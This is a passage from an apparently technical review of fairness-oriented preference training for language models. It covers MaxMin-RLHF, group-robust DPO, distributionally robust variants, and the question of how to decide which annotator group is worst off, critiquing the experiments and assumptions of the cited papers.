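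Log-linear policies meet these conditions because both responses have the same normalizing constant, which cancels and leaves a convex loss. A neural network trained in all its layers does not meet them. Ramesh and colleagues suggest that their result applies to a language model if the developer trains only the final layer and treats the rest of the network as fixed features. This works for one-token answers, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option. In a longer response, each token has its own normalizing constant, which depends on the text before it. The two responses diverge after a few words, so their constants no longer cancel and the loss need not be convex. The guarantee therefore doesn't hold for ordinary chatbot answers, even if only the final layer is trained.

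### The group's name in the prompt

MaxMin-RLHF produces one policy that gives everyone the same distribution of responses to a given question, so in the 80/20 example it produces response A half the time. If the prompt names the user's group, a policy can instead produce A 90% of the time for the majority and 10% of the time for the minority, the same rates each group would get from a model trained for it alone.

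Ramesh and colleagues prove the general version as Lemma 4 of their preprint (Lemma B.1 in the published paper). Let $\pi^*$ be the best policy for ordinary RLHF with rewards that depend on the group. As before, $\pi^*$ is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{r/\beta}$, and $Z(x_g)$ is the sum of that expression over all responses. For any policy $\pi$, group $g$'s expected reward minus the KL penalty equals

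$$\mathbb{E}_{x_g}\Big[\beta \ln Z(x_g) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x_g) \,\|\, \pi^*(\cdot \mid x_g)\big)\Big]$$

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The second is never positive, and it is zero when $\pi$ matches $\pi^*$ on that group's prompts. Prompts that name different groups are different inputs, so an unrestricted policy can match $\pi^*$ on all of them. That policy is the best possible for every group, so it maximizes both the lowest group's result and the average.

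In the published version, Ramesh and colleagues conclude that adding robustness to the policy objective in this way has no benefit, and they add it to the loss on the comparisons instead. But much the same argument applies to that loss. With enough data, an unrestricted policy that sees the group's name can minimize each group's DPO loss separately. In the 80/20 example, both losses would fall to 0.33 no matter how the developer weighted the groups, so worst-group training could not reduce either one further.

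The weights matter in practice because the groups share the model's parameters, the data are limited, and training stops before every group's loss reaches its minimum. A step that improves the answers for one country may make them worse for another, or may use up training time. GR-DPO's weights determine which group's errors training reduces first. That can be useful, but it doesn't settle a disagreement about values, because there is none to settle when the policy can answer each group separately.

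If the developer leaves the group's name out of the prompt, both groups share a single prompt, the lemma no longer applies, and GR-DPO produces the coin flip from the fairness section, with a loss of 0.69 for each group. The paper's opening illustration looks like this case. Two groups disagree about whether social media platforms should enforce stricter regulations, and the prompt shown names neither group. With the names added, the model could argue for regulation to one group and against it to the other. A developer may not want that, and would also have to know which group each user belongs to.

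### Tests on simulated groups

The paper's simulated experiments use two groups, eight responses to each prompt and a log-linear policy with four parameters. The prompts are random points in a square. Each run has 300 comparisons, in which the response with the higher true reward always wins, and the results are averages over 20 runs. Ramesh and colleagues compared GR-DPO and GR-IPO with ordinary DPO and IPO, and with importance weighting, which weights each comparison by the inverse of its group's size. They measured the worse-served group's loss on new comparisons and its reward error. Reward error is how much less reward the group gets from the policy's top-ranked response than from its true favourite.

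They made the groups differ in three ways:

- Only in size, with 20% of the data from one group and 80% from the other. The robust methods did slightly better than importance weighting, which already corrects for size.
- Only in difficulty. One group compared responses that were as far apart as possible, and the other compared near neighbours. Importance weighting has no effect here because the groups are equally large, and the robust methods did better on both measures.
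- In both size and difficulty. This is where the robust methods had their clearest advantage over importance weighting.

This fits Sagawa and colleagues' comparison of equal weights with Group DRO. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that their method offers no significant advantage when the groups are balanced and about equally difficult.

In the main simulation, both groups assign exactly the same reward to every response, though the paper doesn't discuss this. Their reward parameters are swapped, (1, 3, 1, 3) for one group and (3, 1, 3, 1) for the other, but their features are swapped too, and the two swaps cancel. The policy has trouble because it must use one set of parameters for both groups, and the swapped features mean that each group needs a different set. The simulation therefore tests how the policy shares limited capacity between the groups.

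An experiment in the appendix comes closer to a real conflict. Both groups have the same features and only their reward parameters are swapped, so the groups want different things and the policy can't tell them apart. When the groups also differed in difficulty, GR-DPO had the lowest worst-group reward error of all the methods. GR-IPO reduced the worst-group loss, which it optimizes, but its worst-group reward error was higher than that of ordinary IPO, so the worst-served group got worse responses. Ramesh and colleagues attribute this to overfitting.

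### Survey answers from five countries

Ramesh and colleagues also tested the method on real people's opinions, using GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of 2,554 multiple-choice survey questions on topics such as politics, religion and technology. The dataset gives the percentage of respondents in each country who chose each answer. They used Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google with about two billion parameters.

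The prompt asked how people in a named country would answer a survey question, and the model had to reply with the letter of an option. Ramesh and colleagues first trained the model to give each country's most popular answer, using one pass through the data. They then made comparisons in which that answer was preferred to another option picked at random, and trained on these with either IPO or GR-IPO. For this second stage they used LoRA, which trains small additions to every layer and leaves the original weights fixed, so the convergence result does not cover this experiment. They used 80% of the data for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing, and repeated the training with five random seeds.

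| Country | Examples | Share of data | Test examples (10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 572 | 23% | about 57 |
| Egypt | 570 | 22% | about 57 |
| India | 376 | 15% | about 38 |
| China | 309 | 12% | about 31 |
| Japan | 712 | 28% | about 71 |

Averaged over the seeds, GR-IPO had a lower loss than IPO on the worst-off country and ranked more of that country's test pairs correctly. It also narrowed the gap in loss between the best- and worst-served countries. The results appear only in plots, where worst-group accuracy seems to have risen by a few percentage points. Each question accounts for 1.4 to 3.2 points in these test sets, so the gain may be only one or two questions per run.

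Some of GR-IPO's gain over IPO might come from the learning rate schedule and not from the group weights. Ramesh and colleagues lowered the learning rate whenever the validation loss stopped improving, but they used the average loss for IPO and the worst group's loss for GR-IPO. They didn't test importance weighting or GR-DPO on these data.

The paper identifies the worst-off countries only as groups 2 and 5. These are probably Egypt and Japan, the second and fifth countries in the table above, because the paper's appendix and the slides that Ramesh and colleagues prepared for the NeurIPS conference both list the countries in that order. Neither group is small, since Japan has the most data of the five and Egypt has almost as much as Nigeria. If so, importance weighting would have reduced Japan's share of the total weight from 28% to 20%, although Japan was one of the groups that needed more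 weight.

Size probably wasn't the main cause. Groups 2 and 5 already had the lowest accuracy after the first stage of training, before IPO or GR-IPO began. Ramesh and colleagues infer that these countries' answers were harder for Gemma. GR-IPO raised the weights of both groups during training, as it should if the countries differ in difficulty.

The experiment protects countries as groups but ignores disagreement within them. Suppose 40% of a country's respondents choose option A, 35% choose B and 25% choose C. Option A then wins all its comparisons, and B never wins, even against C. The 60% who didn't choose A have no influence on the target. A country that splits 51 to 49 produces the same training data as one that splits 95 to 5. Ramesh and colleagues describe their goal as matching each country's full distribution of answers, but their training data show only which answer was most popular.

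IPO could have represented such splits. If a fraction $p$ of judgements favour one of two responses, the squared loss is smallest when $h_\pi$ for that response is $(2p-1)/(2\beta)$. With $\beta = 0.01$, the value used here, the target is 50 for a unanimous choice and 10 for a 60–40 split. Because the most popular answer was always treated as the preferred one, every pair had a target of 50.

This makes the test closer to the classification problems in the fairness section than to a conflict of preferences. The question of what most Egyptians in the survey chose has a correct answer, and it doesn't compete with the correct answer for Japan. The results are modest evidence that reweighting helps a small model predict the majority's opinion in the countries where its predictions are worst, but they don't show how the method works when people disagree about what a model should say to everyone.

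### Two confusing names

Ramesh and colleagues abbreviate their method to GRPO, but the abbreviation usually refers to Group Relative Policy Optimization, a reinforcement learning algorithm that researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced, also in 2024. That algorithm generates a group of responses to the same prompt and rewards each one according to how its score compares with the group's average. It has nothing to do with groups of annotators and doesn't protect the worst-off.

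The word "minimax" is similarly confusing. In *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) train a model to find the minimax winner, a concept from social choice theory. They set up a game between two policies, in which a policy wins when people prefer its response to the other's. The minimax winner is a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. It is useful when pooled preferences are circular. If people prefer response A to B, B to C, and C to A, no reward function can reproduce those preferences. But if all three preferences are equally strong, a policy that produces each response a third of the time can't lose to any other on average.

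This game takes the minimum over competing policies and uses the preferences of the whole pool. A minimax winner can leave a significant part of the population consistently unhappy, although Swamy and colleagues suggest it never does. In the 80/20 example, response A wins 74% of the pooled comparisons, so the minimax winner always produces A and the minority never gets B.

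## Who counts as a group: labels, clusters and unlabelled minorities

Group Robust Preference Optimization protects only the groups the developer names, and MaxMin-RLHF protects only those it finds by clustering annotators. Either method can overlook a badly served minority whose members are scattered across the named groups or the clusters. Other methods use no groups and guard against any sufficiently small change in the data, which may or may not help a minority.

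### Named groups

A label such as country or age hides disagreement within the group. Suppose country 1 contains the 80/20 split from the earlier examples, and everyone in country 2 prefers response A with probability 0.6. With the best single prediction for each country, the average loss is 0.57 in country 1 and 0.67 in country 2. Worst-group training therefore puts its weight on country 2, where no model could do better, even though the minority in country 1 has a loss of 1.24.

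Labels can also be wrong. Survey respondents may hide their religion or sexual orientation, and developers sometimes guess a person's group from a postcode or a photograph. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups*, worked out how much harm this can do. Suppose a model meets a fairness criterion on the recorded groups $\hat G$. On the true group $j$, it can miss the criterion by at most the total variation distance between the data of the group's real members, $p_j$, and the data of the people recorded as members, $\hat p_j$. If the labels at least get the group's size right, that distance is no larger than the share of its members who have the wrong label:

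$$\text{violation}_j \;\le\; \mathrm{TV}(p_j, \hat p_j) \;\le\; \Pr(\hat G \neq j \mid G = j)$$

For a small group this share can be large even when few labels are wrong. Suppose 10 of 100 people belong to a minority, and four of them are recorded as majority while four majority members are recorded as minority. About 4% of the majority then have the wrong label, but 40% of the minority do. If the model's error rate is 40% for the true minority and 10% for everyone else, it is 28% for the recorded minority. A developer training for the worst recorded group might then focus on another group with an error rate of 30%.

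Wang and colleagues offer two remedies. The first protects against every distribution within the distance that could separate a recorded group from the true one. This guarantees the result for the true groups, but it is very cautious. In the example, the developer would have to plan for a minority error rate of 28% + 40% = 68%. The second uses a small extra dataset that contains both the true and the recorded groups. The developer uses it to estimate how often each recorded label goes with each true group, and protects only against group assignments that fit those estimates. The two groupings can be of different kinds, so country of residence, for example, could serve as an imperfect record of the language someone speaks at home.

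Correct labels may still miss people who belong to two groups at once. Suppose a reward model predicts annotators' choices with the following accuracy, and the four combinations of age and gender are equally common:

| | Men | Women | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 90% | 50% | 70% |
| 40 and over | 50% | 90% | 70% |
| All | 70% | 70% | 70% |

The model performs well when annotators are grouped by age or gender alone, but it does no better than chance for younger women and older men. Kearns and colleagues named this problem "fairness gerrymandering" in 2018. They proposed checking every group that a simple rule can pick out from the recorded attributes, not just those defined by one attribute. But the number of groups grows quickly as attributes are combined. Ten attributes with two values each produce 1,024 groups, and many of these will contain too few annotators to train a reward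 model or even to measure a loss reliably.

### Groups inferred from choices

Clustering doesn't require labels for age or country, but it does require a record of which comparisons came from the same person, and enough comparisons from each person. Suppose two groups differ mildly, so that on every pair, members of one choose the more detailed response with probability 0.6 and members of the other with probability 0.4. Even if the reward models are already correct, one comparison places an annotator in the right group only 60% of the time. This rises to 73% with nine comparisons, 85% with 25, and 98% with about 100. The simulated groups in the MaxMin-RLHF experiments were much easier to tell apart.

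With one comparison per annotator, clustering can produce groups that don't reflect real differences in preference. If everyone in a population prefers A to B with probability 0.6, expectation-maximization with two reward models can assign the people who happened to choose A to one model and those who chose B to the other. Each model then fits its group's choices perfectly. Max-min training on these models would protect the 40% who chose B as a minority, even though their preferences are the same as everyone else's.

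This is not a fault that a better clustering algorithm could fix, because the data don't contain the answer. Consider two populations:

- In the first, everyone prefers A to B with probability 0.6, so A has the higher reward for everyone, by 0.41.
- In the second, 80% of people prefer A with probability 0.75, and the other 20% choose it only once in a thousand times. Their dislike is so strong that the average reward favours B by 0.50.

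In both populations, A wins 60% of anonymous comparisons. A developer who sees only those comparisons, however many, can't tell which population produced them, and so can't tell which response has the higher average reward or whether a minority exists. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved a version of this earlier, and Shirali and colleagues extend it to any continuous model of how rewards affect choices. Shirali and colleagues also prove that the usual kind of estimator, which minimizes an average loss over the data, can't reliably recover even the variance of people's reward gaps.

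### What richer feedback recovers

It helps to know that two answers came from the same person. If each annotator judges the pair twice, independently, then in the first population 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of people choose A both times. In the second, 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.75 = 45% do. The excess over 36% reveals that people differ. Shirali and colleagues train a model to predict such joint answers, use it to estimate the variance $V$ of the reward gap across people, and correct the DPO formula for the probability that a response wins:

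$$P \approx \sigma(h) + \frac{\alpha}{2}\, \sigma''(h)\, V$$

Here $h$ is the average reward gap that the policy implies, $\sigma''$ is the second derivative of the logistic function, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. Ordinary DPO has $\alpha = 0$. In a small simulation with three types of user, the average reward was highest near the favourite responses of the two outer types. DPO favoured responses in the middle, while the corrected version favoured those where the average reward was highest.

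The correction is an approximation, and it is poor when a few people feel very strongly. In the second population above, the true variance is about 10, but the formula for $V$ gives about 1.6 even if the developer knows the average gap. The correction therefore works worst for the people whose preferences averaging is most likely to override.

If the developer knows the types and can get an answer from each of them on every pair, the average can be recovered exactly. Let $d_u$ be the amount by which type $u$'s reward for A exceeds its reward for B. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the odds that all types choose A rather than all choosing B are

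$$\frac{\prod_u \sigma(d_u)}{\prod_u \sigma(-d_u)} = e^{\sum_u d_u}$$

so the unanimous answers alone reveal the sum of the gaps. A developer can fit a policy to these answers with a slightly modified DPO loss. Surprisingly, Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, no loss of this kind can use the other answers and still be sure of finding the right policy. It has to discard every pair on which anyone disagreed. With ten types who are each indifferent between two responses, that would leave about one pair in 500.

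They tested this loss by training Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, for three simulated types who preferred long, short or medium-length text. Its ranking agreed with the true average reward on 71.7% of test pairs, compared with 67.4% for ordinary DPO. But they made the training data by repeatedly drawing answers from the three types until all three agreed, which real annotators would be unlikely to tolerate. They suggest a more practical method when the types are known, which is to fit a reward model for each type, average the rewards, relabel the data and run ordinary DPO. One could also use those reward models for max-min training.

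Asking people to choose among three responses can reveal differences between populations that pairwise comparisons miss, even if each person answers only once. Suppose that in one population everyone is indifferent between A, B and C, and that in another, half the people rank them A, B, C and half rank them C, B, A. Every pair splits 50 to 50 in both populations. But when people pick the best of the three, the first population chooses each a third of the time, and the second never chooses B. For this reason, Chidambaram and colleagues argue for collecting rankings of three or more responses. They also developed a version of DPO that uses expectation-maximization to find hidden types of annotator. Shirali and colleagues point out that identifying the types still takes further assumptions, and it also takes data that most preference datasets don't have.

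### Robust training without groups

A developer who can't identify groups can still use distributionally robust optimization with a ball around the data. Hashimoto and colleagues showed that a large enough ball contains every group above a chosen size. Several papers have since applied the idea to preference training, and they differ in what may vary inside the ball.

*Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) lets the whole data distribution vary. Its two methods, KLDPO and WDPO, limit the distance from the training distribution using KL divergence and Wasserstein distance respectively. Wasserstein distance measures how far one distribution's examples must move to match another's. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović, 2025) uses total variation distance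 and applies it to reward models and policy training as well as DPO. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Verma and colleagues, 2025) introduces DPO-PRO, which lets only the labels vary. *TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026) sets separate limits for group shares, prompts and labels.

| Method | What may vary | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| KLDPO, WDPO | Prompts, responses and labels together | Both did better than DPO as simulated preferences shifted from fear to anger |
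| Robust RLHF and DPO with total variation | Whole comparisons for reward models and DPO; only prompts in policy training | Better results on unfamiliar datasets, with marked gains on reasoning |
| DPO-PRO | The probability that one response beats the other, pair by pair | More robust than DPO when the researchers added noise to the preferences |
| TPO | Group shares, prompts and labels | Accuracy on the worst cluster of texts was 81.7%, against 76.2% for DPO, when the clusters' shares changed |

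#### Letting everything vary

KLDPO comes closest to protecting an unlabelled minority. It gives comparison $i$, with loss $\ell_i$, a weight proportional to $e^{\ell_i/\tau}$, so a low temperature $\tau$ concentrates training on the comparisons that the policy gets most wrong. If a minority's choices have high losses, they gain weight even if no one has identified the minority.

In the 80/20 example, the high-loss comparisons are the 26% of the pool in which B won. Of those 26 points, 18 come from the minority and 8 from majority members who chose B, so about 70% of the extra weight goes to the minority. But if there were no minority and everyone chose A with probability 0.74, B would still win 26% of comparisons, and those comparisons would get the same extra weight. KLDPO therefore has the same weakness as Hashimoto and colleagues' ball, which doesn't distinguish a minority from noise.

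The fear-to-anger experiment doesn't test this. Xu and colleagues trained GPT-2 on labels from a single blended reward, mostly fear with a little anger, and evaluated it on blends with more anger. The training data contained no minority view, so the result concerns a change in everyone's preferences. In a second experiment, they trained Llama-3.1-8B on scores from a reward model and tested it on standard benchmarks. KLDPO raised the score for following instructions from 0.62 to 0.75 but lowered a multistep reasoning score from 0.44 to 0.36. This run used a temperature of 0.01, at which the published formula gives a comparison about 150 times the weight of one whose loss is 0.05 lower, so a few examples could dominate each update.

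Xu and colleagues present the two methods together, but the practical form of WDPO keeps all the weights equal and adds a penalty when small changes to an example sharply change the loss. This makes the policy less sensitive to such changes but doesn't shift weight toward badly served people.

With total variation distance, the worst case in a ball of radius $\rho$ moves a share $\rho$ of the weight from the examples with the lowest losses to the one with the highest. In a batch of ten comparisons with $\rho = 0.2$, the two with the lowest losses get no weight and the one with the highest gets 0.3. A group that supplies a fifth of the data can be as far as 0.8 from the pool, and a radius large enough to be sure of covering it could put most of the batch's weight on one comparison. Mandal and colleagues were mainly concerned with prompts that differ from the training prompts. In the policy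 stage of their method, only the prompts vary, and one reward model scores all the responses. That could help people who ask unusual questions, but not people who want a different answer to a common question.

#### Separating a minority from noise

Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning*, tried to avoid protecting mistakes. Working on classification, they train a second model to predict where the first one has high losses, and use its output $f$ to weight the $n$ training examples:

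$$\lambda_i = 1 + n\,\frac{f(x_i, y_i)}{\sum_k f(x_k, y_k)}$$

The second model receives each example's features $x_i$ and label $y_i$, but not the person's group. If it is simple enough, it can pick out errors that share a pattern but not errors scattered at random. A linear model worked best on the small datasets tested. On predictions of income, law school admission and reoffending, the method improved results for the worst-off group more than Hashimoto and colleagues' ball did. Its performance still fell as the researchers added noise to the labels.

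The same idea might work for preferences. A simple second model could learn that the policy has high losses whenever the longer response won, and raise the weight of those comparisons. That would help a minority who consistently like detail. It would do little for people whose shared preferences don't follow any pattern the second model can represent, and a more flexible second model would start to fit noise.

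#### Letting only the labels vary

Kim and colleagues argue that letting prompts and responses vary wastes effort on unlikely texts, because developers already control how they collect those. The uncertain part is $q$, the probability that people prefer the first response in a pair. DPO-PRO allows it to move, in whichever direction raises the loss, to

$$\hat p = q \pm \sqrt{\rho\, q(1-q)}$$

with a cap at 0 and 1. The range is widest when people are evenly split and vanishes when they all agree, so the method mostly stops the policy from being confident about contested pairs.

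DPO-PRO is designed to handle noise, but it can also help a minority. In the 80/20 example, $q$ is 0.74. With $\rho = 0.1$, the range runs from about 0.60 to 0.88, and the best robust prediction is 0.60, the end nearer to 0.5. The minority's loss falls from 1.24 to 0.88, and the majority's rises from 0.41 to 0.55. If $\rho$ is 0.3 or more, the range includes 0.5, and the best prediction is 0.5, as in max-min training. But DPO-PRO would make the same predictions if there were no groups and everyone preferred A with probability 0.74, and everyone would then be worse off.

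It also needs several votes, or an estimated probability, for each pair. With only one vote per pair, $q$ is 0 or 1 and the method is identical to DPO unless the developer softens the labels first. Softening them all by the same amount reduces confidence on every pair, contested or not.

#### Adding groups back

TPO combines Group DRO with protection against changes within each group. Its label component lets a share $\rho$ of a group's labels flip. The best value for the reward gap implied by the policy is then $\ln((1-\rho)/\rho)$, or about 2.9 for $\rho = 0.05$, whereas ordinary DPO keeps increasing the gap. TPO's prompt component slightly changes each prompt's numerical representation in the direction that raises the loss. With both components switched off, TPO can reduce to Group Robust Preference Optimization.

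Jian and Yang tested the components separately on the Emotion dataset, using six groups and changing the groups' shares between training and testing. This is the kind of change that group weights should handle best. With Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model from Alibaba, the worst group's accuracy was as follows:

| Training | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| DPO | 76.2% |
| TPO, group weights only | 76.8% |
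| TPO, labels only | 78.0% |
| WDPO | 78.9% |
| TPO, prompts only | 80.4% |
| TPO, all three | 81.7% |

Group weights alone added almost nothing, and with a small Llama model they made no difference (83.4% with or without them). Jian and Yang formed the groups by clustering prompts and responses, so each group is a set of similar texts, not a set of people. We therefore can't tell from this experiment whether group weights help people who disagree about the same text.

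### When the largest group is the worst matched

So far the unprotected minority has mostly been small, but Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026), in *The Ghost Annotator*, give a reason to distinguish being unprotected from being small. They asked four open models, with about one to eight billion parameters, to rate online posts for offensiveness, violence and similar qualities, and compared their ratings with human annotators'.

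For each annotator, they measured how badly the model's predicted probabilities fitted that person's ratings, and summarized the scores by their quartiles. They made a similar profile of each model from the posts where its rating matched none of the human ratings. For each model, they then took the quarter of annotators with the most similar profiles and checked those annotators' demographic groups. If demographics made no difference, about 25% of every group would be in that quarter.

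The annotators all came from one demographically balanced dataset about offensiveness. The researchers built the models' profiles from this dataset and three others.

| Group | Annotators | Closest quarter, profiles from other datasets | Closest quarter, profiles from the same dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men 18–30, Sub-Saharan Africa | 169 | 21–22% | 13–27% |
| Women 18–30, Western Europe | 167 | 25–26% | 24–28% |
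| Women 18–30, Sub-Saharan Africa | 149 | 23–24% | 19–25% |
| Women 30–50, Oceania | 133 | 28–29% | 29–35% |

Young men from Sub-Saharan Africa were the largest group, and the models usually matched them least. They had the lowest share of the ten groups compared in all twelve pairings of a model with one of the other datasets. On the annotators' own dataset, they had the lowest share for only two of the four models, and the second-highest for Llama-3.1-8B.

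Lai and colleagues call the misalignment robust, which seems too strong. A share of 21.5% means about 36 of the 169 men were in the closest quarter. One would expect about 42, and chance could easily produce a difference of six. The twelve results come from the same annotators and barely differ, so they aren't twelve separate confirmations. The group is also only two people larger than the next largest, and far from a majority.

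Even so, a group's size in the annotator pool is evidently a poor guide to how well a model fits it. Lai and colleagues suspect that the models' pretraining data contain few Sub-Saharan African views on what is offensive. They didn't test this, but if they are right, the group is a minority in the pretraining data though not among the annotators, and recruiting more of its members wouldn't be enough. A developer who weighted each annotator by the inverse of the group's size would give these men less weight than anyone else in the table. Worst-group training could avoid that mistake, but the choice of label would still matter. If the label were just "Sub-Saharan Africa", the young men's 21–22% would be averaged with the young women's 23–24%.

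## Deciding which group is worst off: loss, reward and regret

Worst-group training needs a measure of how well each group is doing. MaxMin-RLHF uses a group's average reward, and Group Robust Preference Optimization uses its loss. Both measures can identify the wrong group as worst off, because reward levels include an arbitrary constant and loss is high for any group whose members disagree among themselves. Some researchers therefore use regret, which is how far a group falls short of the best it could get from a model trained for it alone.

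### The undetermined constant in rewards

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two responses' rewards, so comparisons determine each group's reward only up to an added constant, which can differ from prompt to prompt. Averaged over prompts, this constant shifts the group's expected reward by the same amount under every policy.

The data can determine even less about the rewards. In their paper on *BA-DPO*, a method for removing biases that annotators share, Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) prove that the rewards of each compared pair can shift by any amount and fit the data equally well, as long as both responses shift by the same amount. If annotators compared response A with B and C with D, but never compared across the pairs, their choices don't determine how the rewards of A and B relate to those of C and D.

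This matters as soon as a developer compares one group's reward with another's. Suppose only two policies are available to serve groups A and B:

| | Group A | Group B | Lowest | Group B plus 1 | New lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Policy 2 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 1.2 |

The max-min rule picks policy 2. Adding 1 to all of group B's rewards does not change which choices its members would make, but the rule then picks policy 1.

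Minimax regret selects policy 1 both times. The best available reward is 2 for group A and 1.4 for group B, so policy 1 gives group B a regret of 0.4 and policy 2 gives group A a regret of 0.8. Adding 1 to group B's rewards also raises its best available reward by 1, so the regrets don't change. Policy 1 also has the higher total reward, and the gap stays at 0.4 because the added 1 raises both totals equally.

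Chakraborty and colleagues do not correct for the constant in their objective or their algorithm. Training the reward models doesn't correct for it either, because a constant added to a model's output cancels from the loss, so its gradient is zero and it keeps its initial value. Starting every group's model from the same network would make these constants equal at first, but training on different comparisons can then shift the models' average rewards by different amounts. In the 80/20 example, a relative shift of 2.2 between the groups was enough to change the policy from an even split to the minority's ideal.

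The paper's impossibility theorem doesn't have this problem. It measures a group's loss by the alignment gap, which is a regret, so the constant cancels. But the paper's training objective uses a different measure.

### Comparing welfare between people

Economists had studied this difficulty decades earlier. Chakraborty and colleagues take the egalitarian rule from a later edition of Amartya Sen's *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970), which examines what information about people's welfare each rule requires. Applying max-min requires comparing levels of welfare, to tell whether one person is worse off than another, while maximizing a sum requires comparing units, to tell whether one person gains more than another loses.

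In 1977 the economists Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers made this precise by asking which changes to people's utilities leave a rule's ranking of options intact. Adding a different constant to each person's utility never changes which option has the larger sum, but it can change which has the higher minimum. Applying the same increasing function to everyone's utility can change the ranking by sums but preserves the max-min ranking. They also proved that if adding separate constants must not affect a rule's ranking, and the rule meets a few other conditions such as treating everyone alike, it must rank options by the sum.

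A Bradley-Terry model leaves these separate constants undetermined. If everyone's choices are equally noisy, separate reward models for each group therefore give a developer enough information to maximize the average reward but not to apply the max-min rule. This is a problem for MaxMin-RLHF, whose justification relies on the egalitarian rule.

One can still set the levels by assumption, as Aouad and colleagues do when they assume that one option is worth zero to every user. For a chatbot, this option might be giving no answer. But someone asking about chest pain loses more from getting no answer than someone asking for a limerick, and no comparison between responses would reveal that difference. The assumption does little harm in their paper because they want the average, but max-min training would depend on it.

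*Direct Preference Optimization With Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2024) considers setting each person's lowest reward to zero. With a language model, the lowest reward probably belongs to gibberish that no annotator saw, so the zero point would depend on how the reward model extrapolates. Asking people to rate their satisfaction would measure levels directly, but only if a 4 out of 5 means the same to everyone. Rawls avoided much of this problem by comparing primary goods such as income, which an outsider can count.

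Ferrara and colleagues' model has a similar undetermined constant, which controls how much the trained policy favours a given attribute. They call choosing its value a normative decision that the labels do not settle, and the same seems true here.

### Groups that disagree among themselves

Loss avoids the problem of the constant, because the Bradley-Terry loss contains only reward gaps. It has a different flaw, which is visible in a formula from Chakraborty and colleagues' proofs. If a fraction $p_u$ of group $u$'s choices favour the first response and the model predicts $q$, the group's expected loss is

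$$L_u(q) = \mathrm{KL}(p_u \,\|\, q) + H(p_u)$$

The first term measures how badly the prediction fits the group. The second is the entropy of the group's choices, which no model can reduce. It is zero if the members always agree and 0.69 if they split evenly.

Suppose 95% of a united group's choices favour response A, while a divided group splits 60 to 40. Their lowest possible losses are 0.20 and 0.67. If the model has to make one prediction for both, the measure of who is worst off determines the result:

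| Rule | Prediction | United group's loss | Divided group's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimize the highest loss | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Minimize the highest loss above the group's floor | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.77 |

Under the first rule, the divided group gets the prediction that suits it best, and the united group has no influence, even though its preference is clearer.

If the prompt names the group, as in Group Robust Preference Optimization, the policy can reduce each group's loss to its floor. The divided group's loss is then still 0.47 higher, so its weight keeps growing. From equal weights, with a step size of 0.1, 100 updates at those average losses would give it more than 99% of the weight. Almost all further training would then go to a group whose loss can't fall any further.

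The survey experiment by Ramesh and colleagues couldn't have shown this, because their training data left out disagreement within countries. If they had trained on the original survey percentages, a country might have received extra weight simply because its citizens disagreed.

### Subtracting a baseline

The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline $b_g$ from each group's loss before looking for the worst:

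$$\min_\theta \max_g \; \big\{ L_g(\theta) - b_g \big\}$$

In 2019, Oren and colleagues trained language models to cope with an unknown mixture of topics. Some topics are harder than others for any model to predict, so they subtracted the loss of a much simpler model on the same topic from the loss of the model being trained. They trained on a mixture of news and reviews of restaurants and businesses, then tested on reviews alone. Their method reduced perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next word, by 5.5 points compared with ordinary training.

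DoReMi, which Xie and colleagues published in 2023, uses the same idea to choose the mixture of sources for pretraining. They first train a small reference model, then train a second small model with Group DRO on the excess loss, which is the second model's loss minus the reference model's, with negative values set to zero. The average group weights from that second run become the proportions of data for a much larger model. Proportions found with 280-million-parameter models raised an 8-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on a set of tasks by 6.5 percentage points. However, the groups were sources such as Wikipedia and GitHub, and there was little trade-off between them, since predictions improved even for sources that received less weight.

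Groups with opposed preferences are a harder case, and the choice of baseline can determine the result. In the 80/20 example, the pooled model's losses are 0.41 for the majority and 1.24 for the minority. If these are the baselines, both groups start with an excess loss of zero, and changing the prediction in either direction gives one of them a positive excess. The developer would therefore keep the pooled model, which the majority has shaped, and preserve the majority's advantage. If the baselines instead come from separate models, they are 0.33 for each group, and the best prediction is 0.5.

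Alekh Agarwal and Tong Zhang avoid this in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (2022). Their baseline for each distribution $Q$ is the lowest loss that any model in the same class could achieve on it:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{Q} \; \Big\{ L_Q(\theta) - \min_{\theta'} L_Q(\theta') \Big\}$$

If $Q$ ranges over mixtures of known groups, the worst case is still a single group, as in Group DRO. The first term is linear in the mixture weights, and subtracting the second term adds a convex function of those weights, so the maximum lies at a corner, where one group has all the weight. A developer therefore needs only one benchmark model per group. Agarwal and Zhang show that ordinary DRO can do badly when some distributions are much noisier than others, whereas a model with low worst-case regret is close to the best possible on all of them.

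Subtracting the floor has a drawback when the disagreement comes from people with different values. If a country contains the 80/20 split and the baseline is the best single prediction for that country, its excess loss is zero even though its minority is badly served. High raw loss at least gave a developer some reason to look for disagreement within the group.

### MinMax-DPO: regret without a reward model

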